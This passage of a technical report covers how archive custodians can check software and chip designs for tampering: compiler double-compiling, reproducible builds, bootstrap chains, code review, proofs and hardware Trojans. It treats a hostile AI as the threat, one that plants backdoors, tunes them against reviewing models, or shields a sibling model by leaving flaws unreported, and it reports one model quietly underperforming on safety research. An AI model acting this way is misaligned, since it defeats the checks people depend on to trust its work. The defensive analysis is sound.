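X and S will contain quite different instructions, because T and S translate source code differently. But both should behave as s specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input. The makers of S supposedly produced it by compiling s with an earlier copy of S, so an S that hasn't been tampered with will be identical to Y. If S contains Thompson's additions, Y will lack them and the two will differ.

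Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers. The method detected deliberate tampering in one of them, a small Lisp compiler. The largest was GCC, a C compiler widely used in industry, and Wheeler failed many times before the method worked on it.

The proof requires a deterministic build, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. T must support every language feature that s uses, and it must not carry tampering that matches the tampering in S. The custodians must make the comparison on an uncompromised computer. T may be slow, have bugs or even contain a backdoor, as long as none of this affects the two compilations.

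Wheeler recommends first running a control test, in which custodians compile the compiler's source code, s, with the compiler itself, S, and check that the output is identical to S. This often fails, because many organisations do not record everything needed to repeat a build. A compiler with Thompson's backdoor would pass the control test, so passing shows only that the custodians have the right source, tools and settings.

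### What a match proves

If the conditions hold, a match proves that the compiled program corresponds to its source, but not that the source is harmless. If a hostile maintainer put a backdoor in the compiler's published source, T and X would both translate it faithfully and the comparison would succeed.

If an older release of the compiler built S, custodians also need to keep and review that release's source. An attacker could have put self-copying code in it and removed the code from the next release's source. Because custodians have to use the older source in step 1, the backdoor would then return.

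A well-known objection to this kind of check is based on an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler replies that two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same self-copying backdoor by accident, and that only one input matters here, the compiler's own source.

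That answer works well for accidental matches, but it is much weaker against a hostile AI that has worked on both compilers and could match the tampering on purpose. Wheeler rules out deliberate matching by requiring good grounds for trusting compiler T, so custodians have to find those grounds themselves.

One option is an old compiler from a disc that has been in storage since before S existed, because its developers could hardly have planned for S. Another, which Wheeler suggests, is an unreleased compiler. It could be small and slow, since it would only need to compile s. If the custodians wrote one without an AI assistant and kept it offline, an attacker would have little chance to study it.

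### Reproducible builds

Diverse double-compiling depends on reproducible builds, and so does the comparison that could have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) reports that the first mass rebuild of the Debian operating system, in September 2013, reproduced only 24% of packages. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) reports much better results for Debian now. Results still vary widely between package collections. The Reproducible Builds project, which coordinates much of this work, summarised studies of Android apps and Python packages in its July report (Reproducible Builds, 2026) and covered a study of Nix, the package collection behind NixOS, in its June report (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

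| Collection | Identical when rebuilt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release ("forky"), May 2026 | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian's current release ("trixie"), May 2026 | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Security updates for trixie, May 2026 | 82.7% | Levsen |
| Nix packages, 2024 | Up to 93% | Reproducible Builds |
| Android apps from F-Droid that had reproduced when first published | 78% | Reproducible Builds |
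| Popular Python packages | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool | Reproducible Builds |

The Debian figures are for packages built for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors. A stricter set of tests, which varies the conditions between builds, gives 95.4% for forky, with 1,256 packages that built but did not match (Reproducible Builds). The low figure for security updates comes from a small group, with only 15 failing source packages. It still matters to an archive because custodians will be most tempted to hurry these updates through quarantine.

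Most mismatches are innocent. Levsen lists timestamps as the main cause, followed by build paths (the names of the folders used for the build). Other causes include user names, details of the computer, and randomness. *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software* (Cascadian, 2026) reports that many compilers now accept a fixed date in place of the current one. Innocent mismatches are a security problem as well as a nuisance because, as Levsen notes, there might be backdoors among them.

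Debian has begun to enforce the standard. In May 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that new packages could no longer enter the "testing" collection unless rebuilders could reproduce them. The rule also blocks updates to packages that were once reproducible but no longer are. Paul Gevers of the release team said in a follow-up that there would be exceptions (Gevers, 2026).

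An archive needs only a small part of Debian, so custodians may be able to require every package to be reproducible. In June, a developer reported that the basic container image for Debian's "unstable" collection, a minimal working system, had become fully reproducible. On a larger system shown in Levsen's talk, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible. Custodians could fix, replace or drop each package on a list that short.

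Software also becomes harder to reproduce as it ages. The Android study tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced, the oldest from September 2018. Only 83% still built, and 94% of those were identical to the original, which gives the 78% in the table. Missing dependencies (other software the build needed) caused 76% of the failures, which is another reason to import each program's dependencies along with it. The Nix study recreated almost all of its old build environments.

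### Starting from a program small enough to read

Building the first compiler still requires some other tool. Linux distributions usually start from a set of prebuilt programs, including a compiler, instead of building those programs from source. The Guix project, which develops a Linux distribution, puts their combined size at about 250 megabytes and calls them next to impossible to audit.

*The Full-Source Bootstrap* (Janneke, 2023) explains that, since 2023, Guix has been able to start from a 357-byte program called hex0. Hex0 reads a text file of two-digit codes and writes out the matching bytes. A comment beside each code in the file can explain what it does, for example that 58 fetches the number of arguments the user supplied. A person who took one minute per byte to check the codes against the processor's manual would need about six hours for hex0 and, working without a break, about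 475 years for 250 megabytes.

Hex0 builds a slightly more capable program, which builds another, and so on:

1. Hex0 leads to hex1, hex2 and M0, which let people write instructions with names and labels instead of bare numbers.
2. These build a very simple C compiler, cc_x86, which builds a better one, M2-Planet.
3. M2-Planet builds Mes, about 5,000 lines of simple C. Mes runs programs in the language Scheme, including a C compiler.
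4. That compiler builds TinyCC, which builds GCC 2.95.3, a version from 2001.
5. The old GCC builds GCC 4.9.4, which leads to a modern GCC and then to nearly everything else. Guix had more than 22,000 packages resting on the seed in 2023.

The old versions are included because newer ones are harder to build from scratch. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0, released in 2013. Rust is more demanding because building each version requires the previous one. Cascadian reports that a separate compiler written in C++ could build Rust 1.54, leaving 41 more versions to build to reach 1.95. A newer edition of that compiler can build 1.90, leaving only five. Custodians who stored only the latest Rust could not rebuild it from source.

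Guix also relies on software outside the chain. Its build runs on an existing Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, some 73,000 times the size of hex0, directs the first steps. The manual lists the full chain only for the common family of Intel and AMD processors.

The live-bootstrap project removes the need for a ready-made kernel. Its *parts.rst* file describes how the computer starts a tiny program that builds a simple kernel from hex0 code. That kernel runs the early compilers up to TinyCC, which builds a small Unix-like kernel called Fiwix. Fiwix then runs the build until Linux can take over. According to *Exclude bootstrap-seeds from kernel bootstrap images* (Stefanik, 2024), everything on the starting disk is source code except the boot sector. This sector is the first 512 bytes of the disk, which the computer loads when it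 is switched on.

The project also bans several kinds of file that other builds accept, including prebuilt programs other than the seeds and build scripts generated by another tool (live-bootstrap). Files like these helped hide the trigger for the XZ backdoor.

Copying the source onto the starting disk still requires ordinary software on another computer, a problem the project's README describes as unsolved (live-bootstrap). Custodians could reduce the risk by preparing the disk separately on several unrelated machines and comparing the results. They could also print the boot sector and check it by hand.

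The chain does not cover the processor, the disk drive's firmware, or the firmware that loads the boot sector. The stage0-posix project, which supplies the early steps, is looking for hardware developers to continue the work down to the transistors. Thompson warned that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-installed bug in a processor's microcode (its built-in instructions) would be almost impossible to find.

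People can read the short hex0 seed in a day, but they would still have to trust or review the source of Mes, TinyCC, several versions of GCC and everything after them. *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes one outsider's attempt to check and explain the steps. It quotes the warning "NEVER TRUST ANYTHING IN HERE" from the collection of seeds.

The chain also gives custodians another way to use Wheeler's method. They can compile a modern GCC with a compiler built from the seed, use the result to compile the same source again, and compare the output with a distribution's GCC.

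### Three rebuilders vote on a release

Suppose the custodians want to import a new version of the SSH server and ask three people to rebuild it. One uses Debian on an Intel computer and starts from the GCC compiler. Another uses the FreeBSD operating system on an Arm computer and starts from the Clang compiler. The third uses an old AMD computer and starts from the seed chain.

If each of the three compiled the server with their own compiler, the results would differ even if nobody had tampered with anything. They therefore start with Wheeler's two compilations, which should give all three the same compiler, and use it to build the server for the same type of processor. If all goes well, they get identical files. As a small precedent, Cascadian reports that Mes came out bit-for-bit identical on three Linux distributions.

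Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an attacker has tampered with any one rebuilder's result. The custodians accept the file only if all three results match, so they would accept a bad file only if all three contained the same tampering.

| Situation | Chance that a tampered build gets through |
|---|---|
| One rebuilder | 1 in 100 |
| Three independent rebuilders | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three rebuilders sharing one component that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a backdoor | About 1 in 1,000 |
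| One attacker who, after reaching one rebuilder, has an even chance of reaching each of the others | Up to 1 in 400 |

With three independent rebuilders, the risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.000001. If they share a component, the risk is about 0.001 + 0.000001. Nearly all of it comes from that component, so adding ten more rebuilders who also use it would not help. With a single attacker, the risk is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.0025, which is 2,500 times the risk with independent rebuilders and a quarter of the risk with only one rebuilder. An AI that had helped to write all three compilers, or could break into all three computers, would put the custodians in roughly this position.

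None of these figures includes a backdoor in the server's source, which all three rebuilders would compile faithfully.

Existing rebuilders have more in common than this example assumes. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian, but they work from Debian's record of the original build and recreate the same environment, including the same compiler. That is a good way to catch tampering on Debian's own build machines, but it would not catch a backdoor in the compiler package, because every service would use that package. Rebuilding can reproduce a compromised build without anyone noticing, according to a paper by Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki that Reproducible Builds summarises.

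Accepting a release when two of the three agree would, with independent rebuilders, raise the risk from 1 in 1,000,000 to as much as 1 in 3,400. The odd one out could also be right. If GCC and Clang contained the same backdoor, only the seed chain would produce a clean copy, and a majority vote would reject it.

If the rebuilt files don't match, the custodians should find the cause before going further, as they would with mismatched downloads. A free tool called diffoscope shows where two files differ, and the cause is usually a date or a folder name. The comparison must not depend on one machine, so each rebuilder can write their file's hash on paper, and the custodians can compare the sheets by eye.

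### What to store

Custodians should store everything needed to rebuild the software, and keep compiled programs only to save time. For each program, they should store the source code, the source of every dependency, the exact versions of the build tools, and the build settings, including any fixed date. For the compiler, they should also store the seed, the source for every step from the seed to the current version, and computers on which the chain has worked. At present, these should be ordinary Intel or AMD machines. The seed is short enough to print in full, with its comments, on a few sheets of paper.

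The custodians should run the whole chain offline on the spare machines before relying on it, because a missing dependency that is easy to replace now might be impossible to replace during a recovery.

Compiled programs are still worth keeping because people restoring a waterworks may need a working system within hours, long before they can rebuild one. They could start with the stored programs on isolated machines, rebuild from the seed at the same time, and compare the stored and rebuilt programs before connecting anything. If a supplier won't release the source code for its firmware, the archive can hold only the compiled file, its hash, and a note that nobody outside the supplier has been able to rebuild it.

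## Can human or AI reviewers find deliberate tampering in source code?

Rebuilding a program can show that it matches its source, but somebody still has to decide whether the source is safe. Reviewers sometimes find planted flaws, but a skilled attacker can make one look like ordinary code, and large projects change faster than people can read them. Automated tools and AI models can check far more code. A clean report from them is still weak evidence that the code is safe, particularly if the attacker could test the flaw against the same tools. Machine-checked proofs are more promising because custodians can verify them without trusting their authors, although a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to state.

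### Flaws that look like ordinary code

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to hide malicious behaviour in short, readable C programs. In *2014 Winners*, the organiser, posting as XcottCraver (2015), says entries should pass visual inspection by other programmers while, for example, miscounting votes or leaking information to an eavesdropper. One runner-up in an earlier round was only 71 lines long and used a visual trick to hide a flaw in plain view. In *2009 Winners!*, XcottCraver (2013) praised the code as extremely readable.

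The 2015 Underhanded C contest concerned software for arms inspectors. Åkesson's winning program could make a fake nuclear warhead pass as a real one, according to NTI's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. Åkesson used one name for two number formats, so code in one file misinterpreted data from another. A reviewer who read either file alone would have seen nothing wrong.

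Changing a single character can be enough to tamper with source code. Wheeler's *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code* cites a 2003 attempt to subvert the Linux kernel as evidence that the problem is more than academic. The attacker's code contained "uid = 0" where a reader would expect "uid == 0". In C, "uid == 0" tests whether the user is the administrator, while "uid = 0" makes the user the administrator. Developers noticed the change because it appeared in one copy of the code with no matching record in the main one, so nobody had to spot the missing character.

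The contest proves that people can write such code, but it can't show how often reviewers miss it, because the judges know that every entry is malicious and they publish the best ones.

### The "hypocrite commits" affair

Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested Linux kernel reviewers without telling them. In August 2020 they began sending kernel developers patches (proposed changes) under false identities, according to the official report, as quoted by kernel developer Pavel Machek. The patches looked helpful, but the researchers meant them to introduce flaws.

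University of Minnesota researchers sent Linux maintainers five patches from two invented accounts, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, which quotes the news site LWN. One was an ordinary fix sent from the wrong account by mistake, and another was valid because the researchers made a mistake when writing the intended bug. The other three contained real flaws. Maintainers accepted none of the three, though not always because they had noticed the flaw. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* also reports that none of the buggy code reached the main version of Linux.

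That is a good result, but the sample is tiny. Even if the maintainers normally accepted 63% of such patches, they would reject three in a row about one time in twenty.

Most of the dispute was about deception. When the project became public in April 2021, maintainers started to remove the University of Minnesota's earlier contributions, most of which were unrelated to it. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said on 22 April that the university's recent patches appeared to be in good faith. In an exchange with Machek, board member Kees Cook agreed that a statement accusing the university's contributors of bad faith could have distinguished malicious changes from valid fixes more clearly. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for the project and confirmed the board's account, except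 for one missing email address.

The clean-up may be more informative than the experiment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, the board had to re-review 435 of the university's contributions and found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing. All 39 were honest mistakes that had already passed review once. Custodians who learned that a hostile AI had written part of an archived program would face the same job on a much larger scale, because a popular coding assistant may have contributed to thousands of projects, often under its users' names.

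### How much code can people read?

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for 1,500 hours a year, or 300,000 lines a year. A project that changes 3 million lines a year would need ten reviewers to read every change once, or twenty to have two people read each change, and an archive might hold hundreds of projects.

Custodians can reduce the work by importing one release a year and comparing it with the last one they accepted, which lets them ignore anything that developers added and then removed in between. They can also choose small programs. At the same speed, one person could read all of pydiode, the data-diode program, in a little over nine hours, but would need nearly three years to read the outside code that the rival program lidi depends on.

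The calculation also depends on reviewers understanding what they read. The Åkesson entry suggests that they would have to check how each file interacts with the others, which is slower than reading the changed lines in order.

### Catching a backdoor by running the program

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors when a program changes. Lily uses fuzzing rather than an AI model, which means it runs the program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. For each input, it records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if the new version makes an unusual combination of requests that the old version does not make on the same input.

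One of the test cases was vsFTPd, a file-transfer server whose release attackers replaced with a backdoored version in 2011. Anyone who logged in with a username containing ":)" got remote control of the machine. The backdoored release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines, and Lily narrowed the suspicious lines to seven. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read those seven in about two minutes, compared with about seven hours for all 1,407.

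Kokkonis and colleagues planted backdoors based on real attacks and artificial examples in 13 single changes and 50 whole releases. They ran Lily on each one 20 times, for ten minutes each time. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on releases. On harmless versions, it raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on single changes and 4.3% of runs on releases.

Repeating the test makes it less likely to miss a backdoor but raises more false alarms. Lily did worst on releases of the image library libpng, where it caught the backdoor in only 39% of runs. If each run is independent, all ten of ten runs would miss it less than 1% of the time. Five of the 50 harmless releases set off at least one false alarm in 20 runs. At that rate, an archive that imported 60 items a year would probably have about six false alarms to investigate, which is manageable.

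These results probably overstate Lily's chances against a hostile AI. Lily can only catch a backdoor that the fuzzer triggers, and in a sample of ordinary changes the fuzzer reached about 32% of the affected lines on average. An attacker can also make the backdoor activate only with a secret cryptographic key, as in XZ Utils. Random inputs would practically never supply that key, however many times custodians repeated the test.

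A compromised compiler might escape for another reason, because its requests to the operating system could look the same as a clean one's.

Lily also needs a clean earlier version for comparison. Lily can help custodians check new layers, but they would have to audit the archive's baseline some other way. Kokkonis and colleagues suggest a slower tool, ROSA, for finding backdoors already present.

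### AI reviewers

AI models are now very good at finding accidental flaws. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had flagged an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, assessed 1,752 of these serious ones and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were as severe as the model had rated them.

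Those percentages measure how often the model's alarms were correct. They don't measure how many flaws it missed, which matters more to an archive. To estimate that, custodians could plant a few dozen backdoors in copies of archived programs and count how many the model finds. The result would apply only to backdoors similar to those planted, and the model might search more thoroughly than usual if it detected that it was being tested.

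Planted flaws can also behave differently from accidental ones. Many accidental flaws corrupt memory or crash the program, so a tool can confirm them automatically. A planted second password does neither and is closer to a logic bug, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that automated tools rarely detect such bugs. It reports that the simplest of four ways of using language models to find them worked best, but the bugs were mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

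An attacker with a copy of the reviewing model can test backdoors against it before submitting one. Suppose the model catches 95% of the backdoors the attacker writes. The attacker can write 100, have the model review them all, and submit one of the five or so that it misses. The model's detection rate against that attacker would then be close to zero.

Custodians have one advantage, because archived source code does not change while AI models improve. They can recheck old imports with a model that did not exist when the attacker was testing whether the tampering would be detected.

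Using several AI reviewers from the same model family gives less protection than one might expect, because they have probably learned from much of the same data, so a disguise that works on one is likely to work on the others. A reviewer might also share the hostile AI's motive if both are versions of the same model, and it could then recognise a backdoor and decide not to mention it. OpenAI found in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so.

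Custodians can act on an AI reviewer's bug reports and ignore its reports that code is clean. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that a person can check a bug report. If a model identifies an input that opens a backdoor, custodians can try it on a disposable machine without having to trust the model. They have no such test for a report that the code is clean, so such a report should never shorten the quarantine or replace a human reader.

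A hostile reviewer could still raise false alarms, perhaps to keep a genuine security fix out of the archive. Asking for a working demonstration with every alarm would deal with most of these. But some real flaws are hard to demonstrate, so custodians should record an unproven alarm even if they accept the file.

### How a proof can replace trust in its author

A mathematical proof is a clean report that people can check. To use one, somebody writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. An AI or a person then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small program called a kernel checks the proof. (This kernel has nothing to do with the core of an operating system.)

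Take a function that receives two pressure readings, a and b, and returns the larger one. The specification might require the result to be at least a and at least b. The proof has two cases:

1. If a ≥ b, the function returns a. The result is at least a because every number is at least itself, and at least b because that is the case under consideration.
2. If a < b, the function returns b, and the same argument works with the letters swapped.

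The kernel checks that each step follows from a fixed rule and that the cases cover every possibility. This check does not depend on how or why the author found the proof. Real proofs have millions of steps, and the kernel checks each one the same way.

An untrusted author might try to change the statement to be proved or bypass the proof check. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), which uses AI agents to write proofs about the timing of software, guards against both with a separate audit. The audit first confirms that the agents have left the statement unchanged, then checks that they have proved it. It runs in its own process, so nothing the agents did to their working environment can affect it.

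For *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), researchers had Claude agents build programs to check the answers of other software. In each failure the paper describes, the faulty work had passed the agents' own tests. One validator reported full success even though its rules would have accepted a false proof.

### What the 2026 proofs cover

Until recently, proofs of real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

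The project turned 239 existing fuzz tests into specifications. For each one, Claude had to prove that the compiled program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check written into the code). A fuzzer can try only some of those inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

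Two other projects addressed more than crashes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) covers xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the bytes of its compiled code. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol in *AlphaProof Code* (2026), including that someone who steals a user's keys cannot read earlier messages. The last column of the table uses an illustrative speed of 300,000 lines a year.

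| Software | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof | Time for one person to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 | The operating system and a program running on it | 1.6 million | 5 years |
| Signal's protocol code | Secrecy of messages and identity of the people talking | 6.5 million | 22 years |
| 123 open-source libraries | No crashes, memory errors or failed assertions in 239 tests | About 180 million | 600 years |

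The kernel checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them. For Signal, people have to trust about 26,000 lines, which state what the researchers wanted to prove and how the processor behaves. One reviewer could read those lines in 130 hours.

All three projects worked on compiled code, which is especially useful to an archive because custodians would not have to trust the compiler that built the program. If the compiler had added a backdoor that broke the specification, the proof would fail. Trustworthy Systems explains that researchers had already done such a proof for seL4, a small operating-system core. But each proof applies only to one exact compiled file. The library proofs are for RISC-V processors, and Signal's are for 64-bit Arm. Custodians whose spare machines have ordinary Intel or AMD processors would need new proofs or different machines.

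### What the specification leaves out

The pressure function shows how a correct proof can mislead. If readings are never negative, a function that returned a + b would also return at least a and at least b. The kernel would accept the proof, and the controller would act on a pressure that neither sensor had measured. The specification should also have required the result to equal a or b.

The same gap limits the library proofs. Pump firmware that accepted a second password would not crash, so it could satisfy a specification that only rules out crashes. The proofs would still remove a large class of flaws that an attacker could exploit, or plant and disguise as accidents. Ruling out the second password would require a specification that only the owner's password unlocks the controller, and a proof that covers every way to gain access.

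A hostile author could also write a specification that looks right but isn't. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tried this with Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In the proof system Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. Karazoupis used this to write a version of the conjecture that the primes 3 and 3 satisfied for every even number from 6 upwards, even though they only add up to 6. All six kernels in the test correctly accepted the proof, because the statement was true as written.

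AI can help write specifications, but people then have to read them as suspiciously as they would read source code. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) warns that an agent that writes both a program and its tests can make the same wrong assumption in both, so the program passes the tests. Custodians could write the most important requirements themselves before they see the proof. They could also test each specification by planting a backdoor in the program and checking that the proof then fails.

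### Flaws in the checkers

Kernels have bugs too, and AI has become good at finding them. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about number sequences. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of a definition, so it could accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report.

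A week-old copy of nanoda, an independently written kernel, had also accepted the proof. Nanoda did inspect the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. The proof exploited both bugs by putting an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A fix for the nanoda bug had come out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

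Release notes from Lean (2026) describe another kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found days earlier with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof that appeared to pass because of a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean handled text.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that a second kernel is worth the trouble and knows of no case where one caught an error the first had missed. De Moura replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that up-to-date copies would have stopped it. De Moura has the better argument for an archive, because a second kernel may add little protection against honest mistakes, but someone may be designing a proof to fool the first kernel. The extra check also takes little effort.

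Lean now comes with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under close human supervision. Con-leche can check Lean's entire mathematics library in about 100 seconds. But Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a flaw in that kernel could undermine con-leche too. The compiler and supporting software that con-leche runs on could also contain bugs. Con-ron, a second version written in another programming language, reduces that risk.

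The supporting software is a weak point. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million test runs on a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. The tests found a memory error in the Lean software the program ran on and a crash in a part of the program that nobody had tried to prove correct, but no memory errors in the program's own code.

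Custodians should store each proof with its specification and the exact version of every proof-checking kernel that accepted it. An archive sealed in June 2026 would contain a Lean kernel that accepts a false proof of the Collatz conjecture. Whenever someone publishes a flaw in a kernel, custodians should bring in the corrected version through quarantine and recheck the stored proofs with it.

Even with a perfect kernel, users would still have to trust the hardware. Each of these proofs relies on a written description of the processor, and the xv6 team found a mistake in theirs. A program with a valid proof can still misbehave if the description is wrong or if someone has altered the chip so that it no longer matches.

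## How can hardware designs and engineering files be checked?

Custodians can check a chip design much as they check a program, by reading it, processing it with unrelated tools and comparing the results. But they cannot hash a finished chip to confirm that the factory followed the design. Comparing the chip with its drawings under an electron microscope can reveal some changes but misses others, and the process destroys the chip. Engineering calculations need separate checks because malware can make the answers wrong without altering any design file.

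### From a readable description to a chip

A chip design goes through four main stages:

1. Engineers describe the circuit in a language such as Verilog, which looks like source code. They often buy parts of the description from other companies.
2. A synthesis program turns the description into a netlist, which lists the chip's gates (its simplest logic circuits) and the wires between them. It picks the gates from a cell library, a catalogue of small circuits that the factory can make.
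3. Other programs add circuits for testing, position the cells and route the wires. The result is a layout, which shows the exact shapes on each layer of the chip.
4. The factory makes the chip from the layout.

An attacker could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, at any of these stages. A purchased part of the description could contain it, or a tampered synthesis program could insert it into the netlist. At the third stage, an attacker could add an undocumented test port that gives access to the chip's internal data. Someone at the factory, or someone who intercepts the layout on its way there, could swap a few cells.

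Most hidden circuits stay inactive until a rare event triggers them, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose them. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit number, a simulator that tries a billion numbers a second would need about 290 years, on average, to find it.

### Comparing each stage with the one before

If that circuit was added during synthesis, a formal equivalence check can find it much faster. The checking program tries to prove that the netlist and the description give the same output for every possible input. For example, the description might call for an AND gate, whose output is on only when both inputs are on. The netlist might instead use a NAND gate, which gives the opposite output, and an inverter to reverse it. The netlist and the description agree for all four combinations of inputs, so they pass. For a whole chip, the program analyzes the logic instead of trying every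 combination, and a netlist that gives the wrong output for even one 64-bit number fails the check.

The check also depends on an accurate cell library. In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) altered a library so that a cell labelled AND appeared to perform OR and looked smaller than the real OR cells. The synthesis program was set to save space, so it used the altered cell in place of 439 OR cells in part of an open-source processor. The processor's arithmetic was wrong when simulated with the true cells. A leading commercial equivalence checker missed the problem, presumably because it relied on the same altered library.

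Custodians should get the cell library from two sources and compare the copies. They can also build netlists with different synthesis programs and libraries, run the same inputs through all of them on unrelated machines, and investigate any disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues built a tool that automates this kind of comparison. It found seven new bugs in chip designs and detected ten known ones in Yosys, a widely used open-source synthesis program. On three larger processors, however, it reached only about 70% coverage by its own measure after 12 hours.

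### Hidden circuits in the description itself

If a hidden circuit is already in the hardware description, every later stage will include it and the equivalence checks will pass. Somebody has to find it by reading the description or using a detector.

AI can plant these circuits and revise them to avoid detection. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to add hidden circuits to four designs and revise any that a detector caught. The altered designs still passed their normal tests, and up to 68.75% of the hidden circuits escaped detection. An improved detector caught 60% of the hardest set, where an earlier detector had caught none.

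*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better detector, which uses a language model to analyse the description and can point to suspicious lines. It scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed circuits and false alarms. But about 80% of the designs were infected, so a detector that called every design infected would have scored about 0.89. The designs were also small, and a single AI model had planted all the malicious circuits, so the detector may partly have learned patterns typical of that model.

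Larger designs are harder to check for hardware Trojans. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) found in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* that leading detectors failed on industrial-scale netlists. Newer AI models may detect Trojans better, but they would also help attackers. As with source code, custodians should investigate an alarm and give little weight to a clean result.

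### Design tools that custodians can rebuild

Chip design programs rely on ordinary software packages, so the attacks on package repositories could reach them too. *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) identified 717 possible attack routes and rated 60 of them highly feasible. The researchers tried three attacks on Yosys, a chip design program, by replacing shared software that it uses. One attack copied the design, another made Yosys read the wrong file, and the third inserted a line that broke the netlist. The last two would probably be noticed quickly, and none produced a working hidden circuit. But an attacker with the same access could try to insert a change that leaves the design working, which would be harder to notice.

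Custodians can rebuild open-source design tools from source code with the methods used for compilers, then run them on several unrelated computers and compare the resulting netlists and layouts. With closed commercial tools, they can only compare one supplier's results with another's.

The open tools can already produce real chips. *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (Gaber, 2025) describes how a free set of tools developed around an open 130-nanometre manufacturing process. (The number originally referred to the size of a chip's smallest features, and lower numbers mean newer generations.) In March 2026, the FOSSi Foundation (2026) announced support for complete chips on further open processes. *Insights from Basilisk* (Sauter, Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip that can run Linux and was designed with improved open tools. *Open EDA Tools general version* (Martínez-Rodríguez,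 Pustakhod and colleagues, 2026) reports that major gaps remain between open and commercial tools.

Proofs could reduce the need to trust the tools. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a chain of machine-checked work that runs from a theorem, through a verified compiler, to a layout sent for manufacture. The chip is modest, so the work shows that the approach is possible but does not yet show that it works for a full computer.

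### Fast16: malware that changed the answers

The fast16 malware attacked engineering calculations, and its makers prepared for the possibility that someone would repeat them on another computer. Its main parts date from the summer of 2005, about two years before the oldest known version of Stuxnet. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), first published that April, explains how it worked:

1. The malware copied itself to other Windows computers on the same network, using shared folders with weak or default administrator passwords. It did not install itself where it found certain security products.
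2. On each computer, it could install a driver that started with Windows and looked for programs built with Intel's compiler.
3. When Windows loaded one of these programs, the driver compared the code with 101 rules and changed any matching instructions in memory.
4. The program then ran as usual but gave slightly wrong results.

The driver did not need to change the program's file on disk, so a hash of that file computed on a clean machine would still have matched the supplier's hash.

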